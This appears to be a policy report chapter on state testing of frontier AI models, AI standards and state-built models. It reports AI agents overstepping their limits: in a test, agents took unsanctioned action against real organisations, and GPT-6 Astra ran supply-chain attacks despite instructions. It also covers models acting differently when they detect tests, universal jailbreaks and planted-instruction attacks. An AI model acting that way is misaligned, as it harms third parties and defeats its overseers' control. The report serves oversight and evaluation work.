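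## Testing the models

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI placed the model in a simulated company network and told it to take over the network, a task that requires 32 steps. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. The conclusions a minister can draw from these results depend on how the testers produced them.

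### Choosing the risk and building the test

An evaluation starts with a harm the government wants to know about. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. Some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, so it can choose tests based on what attackers are trying to do. A contractor is more likely to offer the tests it already has.

The agency then needs a threshold, a result that would change what the government does. It should set the threshold before the test, because an unwelcome score is easy to explain away afterwards. For hacking, the threshold might be that a model takes over a small company's network without help at least once in ten attempts. Hacking suits this approach because a computer can check whether the attacker got in. Khan points out, however, that nobody yet has metrics for loss of control or for AI that improves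 itself. An official with no technical staff could easily accept a precise-looking score for either risk.

One of the two kinds of hacking task AISI uses is the "capture-the-flag" exercise, which tests for a particular skill by having the model find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

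Real intruders have to combine many such skills, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers record how far each model gets, so they can learn from failed attempts too. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

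In-house skill matters a great deal in designing a range. Every model looks dangerous if the designers leave out the steps that usually stop an intruder, and a capable model may look harmless if they include an unrelated obstacle. Something like this happened with AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks, and in May the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had seen only the April score might have wrongly reassured power companies.

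### Setting up the model

Testers give the model software that lets it work as an agent, and they decide how many tokens it can use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Testers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testers' skill more than the model's.

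To compare models over time, AISI sometimes deliberately limits elicitation, giving each model simple software and only 2.5 million tokens per narrow task. It then estimates the length of task that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

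Without the token limit, recent models complete so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a task length. The limit is therefore sensible, but it means that the 16-minute figure understates what Sonnet 4.5 can do. The staff who chose the limit can explain this to a minister.

AISI's research on political persuasion shows how much a model's training and instructions can affect test results. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots, covering 19 models and 707 issues, then compared their views with those of a control group. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Testers who had tried only ordinary commercial chatbots would have missed much of this. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to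 make the models less accurate. Because participants had agreed to hold these conversations, the study can't show how many voters would listen to a political chatbot for long enough to change their minds.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. The standard way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95 per cent interval, which statisticians calculate from the binomial distribution. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

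P(k successes in 10 attempts) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 attempts succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Successes | 95 per cent exact interval |
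|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |

An official can conclude from the April result that the model can take over a network of this kind, because one success is enough to show it. The exact success rate is less important because an attacker can try again. Even at 7 per cent, ten attempts would give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, provided nobody noticed the failures and shut the attacker out.

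The official can't conclude from these attempts alone that the newer version is better. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance would produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The newer version probably is better, but much of the evidence for that comes from its success on Cooling Tower.

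Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model never does something dangerous in 20 runs, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as 17 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 runs without a case. They can't do that many for every task, so AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

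### Comparing with people and checking for faults

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Its comparison of models with people is therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models. An agency that employs skilled hackers can improve the comparison by having them attempt the tasks, and they may also find tasks that are broken.

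Testers also have to check that the test itself worked properly. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later.

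AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had told them which networks they could attack and some that they could not, but according to OpenAI, it hadn't explicitly told them how they were allowed to use the internet. Government staff had made a mistake similar to a contractor's, and they noticed it because they were monitoring their own systems.

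In a later test, AISI used other AI models to simulate the entire environment, so that nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. This is much safer, but a model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are fake. AISI will probably need both simulations to find dangerous behaviour and tightly isolated networks to confirm what a model can do.

A test report should state which version of the model the testers used, what safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and what they left out. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI noted that the simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. An official who repeated the score without mentioning those conditions would exaggerate the danger.

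Published figures can also change. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 of 10 in a post in May. The difference is too small to affect any decision, but a government needs someone who can find out why the figures differ.

### What state testers have found

AISI and OpenAI disagreed about GPT-6 Astra. In its system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

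AISI, however, gave the models a simulated hacking exercise and found that some attacked software outside it, for example by slipping malicious code into open-source projects. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on that model.

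Both results can be right. OpenAI measured how Astra behaves in ordinary work, where most coding tasks give a model little reason to break the rules. AISI tested it in a situation like those in which models had recently attacked real organisations. A government should care about both results, but a developer has more reason to advertise how its model behaves in ordinary work.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. One could fairly blame the reply for those attacks. AISI's staff also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Testers who understand their own set-up can test an objection like this one.

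AISI has also found ways round safeguards that developers thought were working. Its staff took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way past the model's safeguards against helping with hacking. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI, and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. A company has little reason to credit outsiders with faults its own staff had already found, so this is good evidence that AISI finds faults developers miss. It is weaker evidence against CAISI, which may report some findings privately.

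CAISI's best-known published work is on Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost all of them. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

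The last of these findings is useful to any company considering building agents on DeepSeek's models. The refusal figures matter less, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals. The Commerce Secretary presented the comparison as proof of American dominance. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the same department also promotes American AI, which is a good reason for another country's testers to repeat the work.

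### Effects on safeguards and releases

Developers do change safeguards after state tests. OpenAI says that it fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and that outside testers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

Safeguards have also improved over several generations of models. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI probably deserves some of the credit, although developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards. Every system that AISI tested could still be bypassed.

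There is much less evidence that state tests have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, a problem close to one AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI attributed the decision to its own internal tests. In the US, CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government blocked it, and Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model's development on 30 November 2026, the day the British prime minister warned MPs about AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* gives stronger safety as the reason for the delay and doesn't mention an AISI test.

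State tests have had a clearer effect on what governments tell the public. After AISI's latest hacking tests, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Tests can also give early warning. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, a model anyone could download might match Mythos Preview's April result between August and November 2026. No agency can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a government has until then to help hospitals and power companies prepare.

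### Tests that expire and models that notice them

AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy. It designed the network as a careful company would and planted no weaknesses, so a model had to find its own way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With 12 attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra's success rate is 74 to 100 per cent.

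The range distinguished two generations of models and gave ministers a striking result. But it can't measure any further improvement in success rates, so AISI's staff have to build another. A government needs people who keep building new tests. If it buys a set and expects to use it for three years, it will probably waste most of the money.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have acted differently after detecting signs of a simulation. A model might behave well because someone appears to be watching, or attack more freely because nothing appears to be real. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test and make their simulations more realistic, but neither step guarantees that it will behave the same way outside the test.

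Testers have little time before a release, and developers keep changing the model. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by pointing out that AISI had tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This objection holds for ordinary customers, but not for people who get past the safeguards. Some important tests also take too long. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work could take months, while the American executive order allows the government at most 30 days.

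AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 to warn that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also thought that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Signs of such self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report.

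The directors' point is hard to dismiss, even though AISI may gain funding when ministers worry about AI. Testers can only examine models that exist, so they cannot show today that a safeguard will hold for a much more capable model next year. This lack of evidence does not mean the safeguard will fail. If companies use their models internally to build the next ones, a test just before public release may also come too late. Officials would need to see models during development and have tests for self-improvement that nobody has yet designed.

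### Whether non-profits test equally well

Non-profits seem to make published, unclassified measurements about as well as governments do. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. AISI analysed METR's results and found that this length doubled every 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement makes both estimates more credible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on Apollo Research's alignment tests next to its section on AISI's tests.

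Commercial evaluators can be just as inventive. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, which is in some ways more realistic than a simulated network. Astra did much better than the comparison model but solved none of the hardest challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular also thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. This may be ordinary politeness, but Irregular depends on developers for access, as METR and AISI do.

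Besides using classified knowledge, government testers can brief ministers before the public hears anything. The prime minister received the Zero Energy results before his appearance in Parliament on 30 November, a day before AISI published them. Non-profits, however, can publish findings that a government would prefer to keep quiet. The Trump administration could stop CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, but it had no such authority over METR.

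A government with a small testing budget can take many of its routine capability scores from METR and similar groups and use its own staff mainly for secret or urgent work.

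## Setting technical standards

A government can compare scores from an outside evaluator such as METR with scores from its own testers only if both measured the same thing in the same way. Technical standards make this possible by specifying what to measure and how. They also give lawmakers something precise to refer to, since a law that told companies to "test the model properly" would be too vague to enforce.

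### From a measurement to a standard

To turn AISI's network-takeover test into a standard, an agency would first describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, including the network layout, the software around the model and the token limit. Testers would then need to agree on terms, such as whether it counts as a success if a model takes over the network after a tester restarts a crashed machine.

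Next, several laboratories test the same model and compare results. Chance alone will produce some disagreement. If a model succeeds half the time and two laboratories make ten attempts each, their success rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. With 100 attempts each, a gap that large would almost certainly mean that they had done something differently.

Ministers or a regulator then have to set a pass level, because an experiment can show how often a model takes over a network but not what rate is acceptable. Companies can ignore the standard until a law or contract refers to it.

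Most AI testing is still at the early stages of this process. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the ten-member international network of AI institutes completed its first guidance document in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that both companies helped to found, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

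### Crash tests and airbags

The US car-safety regulator writes the standard for frontal crashes and also tests cars, at its own research centre and through outside laboratories. For years, the standard's main test used a dummy the size of an average man, sometimes without a seat belt, so carmakers fitted airbags powerful enough to protect a man that size. Airbags saved thousands of lives, but by the regulator's count they also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Many were children or small adults sitting too close to the airbag, and most were not wearing a seat belt properly.

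The regulator's engineers could place smaller dummies near an airbag and measure the forces on them. In 2000 the regulator added tests with dummies representing small women and children. Without test engineers, it would have had to rely on the carmakers to tell it what was wrong with its standard and which limits they could meet.

But running tests did not prevent the original mistake. Carmakers' researchers had seen in the 1970s that an airbag could badly injure a child who was too close. General Motors also developed the dummy that the regulator later adopted for frontal tests. The regulator needed its own engineers to correct the standard, but it would have done better to also use more of what the industry knew.

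### Who writes AI standards

Committees of experts write most formal standards, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. A large company can send several people to meetings for years, which a charity or a small ministry often can't afford. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of this committee in 2025 and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent came from civil society. The count doesn't measure how much influence each group had.

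In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A month earlier, the Commission had proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to include small firms, academics, civil society and public authorities. The proposal would also cut the average time needed to write a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026).

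Formal committees have also focused less on the dangers of frontier models than on other matters. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that international work on AI standards had dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethical concerns.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and other participants commented. The drafters also held separate workshops with model developers. The code appeared in July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting. It is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

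In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance with CAISSI. In October 2026, they and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests and that members of a NIST consortium commented on them. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, the kind of detail testers learn by dealing with incidents themselves.

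The largest AI developers want their own standards body. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on one modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The brokers' regulator needs a federal agency's approval for its rules, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies planned to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight.

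The new body would set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and decide which models need evaluation, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report. Its division of work with the American testing centre was unsettled, and some people in the industry feared it would shut out rivals, particularly developers of open models. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the testing centre, was among the possible scientific advisers, so a company-funded body could compete with governments for the few people who can write good tests.

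### Late standards in Europe

European law gives companies a strong reason to want harmonised standards. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade the authorities that it was right.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The committees missed the deadline, and the first harmonised standard for the AI Act arrived only in autumn 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). By then, the EU had postponed the duties that the standard was meant to support.

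The EU AI Act's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Its duties on AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending law delayed these duties because harmonised standards were late and countries were late in setting up the required national authorities. The European Parliament also says in its official summary that the change is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

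Late standards were one official reason for the postponement. The amendment was also part of a wider effort to simplify European digital law, which might have brought some delay anyway. More government engineers on the committees might not have sped up the work, because the Commission had requested the standards more than a year before the Act became law, so the committees had to start from a draft of the Act.

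The Commission first proposed that the duties take effect once standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixes the dates whether or not the standards are ready. This is better because committees with many company members could otherwise have influenced when companies' own duties began. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, partly because it already had a code of practice to support them.

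### Inspect

Some standards arise because people choose to use the same tool. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in May 2024. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the software and a companion project offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. This is AISI's account of its own product, but a competent tester's decision to switch is good evidence of quality.

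Developing the testing software Inspect gives AISI modest influence, because its engineers choose the default settings and the format of the test records, and users will often keep both to save time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that Inspect could become the established standard for public bodies, companies and non-profits. They expect it to lower costs for new testing firms and give British firms an advantage, because those firms could recruit people who already know the software.

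However, AISI can't use Inspect to compel anyone. Anyone who dislikes a change can copy the code and maintain a separate version. Inspect also doesn't determine which test to run, how many tokens to allow or what score is acceptable, so two laboratories using it can still get different results. It mostly helps standard-setting by making methods easier to repeat. AISI's influence will also last only as long as it employs engineers who keep the software useful. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now the founder of Meridian Labs.

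### The British plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the UN that he would use the year to seek common principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its role on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements on them.

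On 30 November the government gave AISI a deadline. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- People can control AI and tell when it is going wrong.
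- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Some of these guardrails are closer to ready to become standards than others. AISI could soon propose what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it and what the report must contain. It could also specify the access that independent experts need. Setting a standard for control is much harder, because AISI's directors doubt that current safety techniques will work for much more capable models. A standard could require companies to use and test those techniques, but passing the tests would not show that a future model was under control.

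AISI's proposals did not appear to be public by early December. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, which leading AI companies helped to write. These are separate from the promised standards, and according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), they aren't meant to shape future regulation. They state, for example, that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which a tester could not measure.

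Diplomacy may take longer than the technical work. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all G20 members backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones. The G20 works by consensus, so the US can block any text, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the US and China on board. The G20 summit in Miami may therefore achieve little. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays Politico's expectation of private talks aimed at a deal a year later. The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

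A smaller group could start setting standards first. Six countries, including Canada and France, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to develop and follow common technical standards under the "Paris call". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

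### Whether governments should write standards early

Countries with no technical staff in the discussion will probably have to accept definitions that others have written. TNW's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that countries which neither build models nor regulate them effectively have the most to gain from international standards and the least capacity to insist on them. Britain's government, which does have technical expertise, published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and ETSI, another European standards organisation, based a standard on it. National standards organisations approved the standard in January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The process took one year, far less than the European average.

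But a government that moves early may write a poor test into law, as happened with airbags. AI makes this more likely because tests become outdated so quickly. If three generations of frontier models are released each year, 18 will come out in the six years that an average European standard takes, and 12 even under the Commission's faster timetable. No model had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range until one new model beat it on every attempt. If a law required companies to use that range, officials would now learn almost nothing from the results about which new models were more dangerous.

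Companies also know things that officials don't. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry tests models for skills that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and presents this as a snapshot because the science is changing so fast. A government that ignored this work would repeat mistakes the companies had already made. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer self-serving but also describes it as a way for democracies to govern AI.

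Governments can reduce the risk of setting standards early by separating the rules that will last from the details that will soon be outdated. A law could require developers to give testers access, report how many attempts they made and keep complete records, since these rules would still make sense in five years. Officials could keep the tests and pass levels in a separate document and give each test an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone justifies keeping it. They should also keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on withheld data.

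### Standards that measure paperwork

The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, check and monitor its systems. Good procedures can prevent harm. The FAA might have heard Boeing engineers' concerns about MCAS, for example, if the company had set up a reliable way to pass them on. But a company can follow careful procedures and still produce a dangerous model, so a standard like this can't replace testing the model.

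Two warning signs of a weak standard are that a company can pass without anyone running its model and that the company chooses its own pass level. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If each company writes its own minimum, all six could comply while doing very different amounts of work.

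Officials should also look at what auditors find. If most of the faults are missing signatures and out-of-date documents, the auditors may be overlooking more serious problems, as the FAA's inspectors did. It is also a bad sign if no company ever fails, though this could mean that the standard has worked and every company has improved.

A government can check a draft standard against past incidents before adopting it. Its staff could apply the draft to company records from just before the Hugging Face breach and see whether it would have exposed the weakness the agents used. A standard could miss one incident and still be useful, since no standard prevents every accident. But if the companies involved would have met the draft standard shortly before most of the serious incidents of 2026, the committee should rewrite it.

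## Deciding whether the state should build its own models

A government can test models and write standards for them without training one. Whether it should also build its own depends on what "build" means, because the cost ranges from about $100,000 to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four levels of building

In the smallest projects, a government trains a model of a few billion parameters from scratch, mainly so that its staff learn how. A government can also train an open-weight model further on its own data. A national general-purpose model is a large model that a state trains from raw text for the whole country to use. In a frontier programme, a state would try to match the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

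| Level | Example | Computing cost | Staff | Time | What an overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models for learning | Singapore's first SEA-LION models | About $100,000 | 5 to 10 | About a year for the first | How training works |
| Adapted open-weight model | Later SEA-LION models | About $150,000 | 5 to 20 | A few months | How retraining changes a model's behaviour |
| National general-purpose model | Switzerland's Apertus | $14 million to $48 million | About 100 | About two years | How large training runs fail, and what records they leave |
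| Frontier programme | None yet | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands | Five years or more | Much of what the leading companies know |

The staff figures and the times for adapted models and a frontier programme are rough guesses based on the kind of work involved. The first three costs assume $2 per chip-hour, roughly what the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, paid to train its open model Olmo 3.1. Lu and colleagues list that training at about 1.4 million chip-hours and $2.75 million. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Olmo has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about one twenty-eighth as much computing, or 50,000 chip-hours.

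Singapore has worked at the two cheaper levels. In late 2022, its government decided to train language models, mostly to gain the expertise. A state-backed team released the first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, about a year later. The team then stopped training models from scratch because companies had begun to release good open models licensed for commercial use. Frontier models were also growing too fast for a government team that could use only legally obtained data.

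The team instead took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on Southeast Asian languages. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one-eightieth of what Apertus needed. The team chose a smaller 27-billion-parameter model for its next version because users in the region found large ones too expensive to run.

Adapting models is probably the most useful of these exercises for an overseer, because testers have to retrain a model to find out what it can do without its refusals. Training a model from scratch also teaches officials about the earlier stages of development, which should help them ask developers better questions. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or nearly eight a day. If a developer's log for a similar run shows no restarts, an official who has trained a model will suspect that the log is incomplete.

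### Advice for governments that want a model

*Buy versus Build an LLM*, by Lu and colleagues, is written for governments that want to provide AI to officials and citizens, and hardly discusses overseeing the companies that make it. It advises governments to weigh control over the model, data protection, cost, economic benefits, available staff and electricity, and how well the model fits national languages and laws. The choice between buying and building can differ by use, so a ministry might buy a commercial service for routine letters and run its own model for tax records.

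Governments that are short of money or experts should adapt an existing open model, because training one from scratch is extremely expensive. Developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run alone. Governments also tend to underestimate the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Good software can double the efficiency of training, but nobody sells a version that works at frontier scale.

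Chips get cheaper while a state waits, but a state that never trains a model builds up what Lu and colleagues call "capability debt", because its staff miss years of trial and error that money can't quickly replace. This is close to Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout. Lu and colleagues suggest small training runs and home-made benchmarks as a cheap way to keep the option of building later. Several of them worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they may be inclined to favour such work, but the sums are small enough that a government would lose little if they were wrong.

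A government can also waste money on a model that works badly or that nobody wants. New York City spent over $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. One investor estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 per cent of the business market for access to language models. If a state model can't attract users away from them, it will do little for the public, though its builders will still learn something from making it.

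### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine it far more closely than most open-weight models. The project began because CSCS had a new public supercomputer, Alps, and researchers wanted to know whether such a machine could train a large language model.

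The state could build its own models, with effort. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that their main training run lasted roughly three months and took over six million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's 10,752 Nvidia superchips. Britain's Isambard-AI could supply about eight times as many chip-hours in a year.

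The developers have not published a cost in money. At $2 per chip-hour, six million chip-hours would cost $12 million, and the allowance for experiments raises this to between $14 million and $48 million. EPFL's *Apertus* mentions an investment of over 10 million chip-hours in Apertus and related models, or about $20 million at the same rate. These figures exclude salaries. More than 800 researchers take part in the wider Swiss AI Initiative, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, but most of them probably did little or no work on Apertus.

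Much of what the Swiss engineers learned was about running a public machine in a new way. Preparing the training text slowed down the storage that other scientists were using. When researchers checked large numbers of websites for permission to use their text, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack. Some early runs were much slower than others for reasons involving the chips, the network and the storage together. An unusual part of the model's design stopped the training software from working until CSCS engineers wrote new code.

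Swiss regulators don't automatically gain any of this knowledge, because the people who have it work for universities and a computing centre. The regulators would have to hire or borrow them.

The knowledge also comes from a fairly small model by current standards. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

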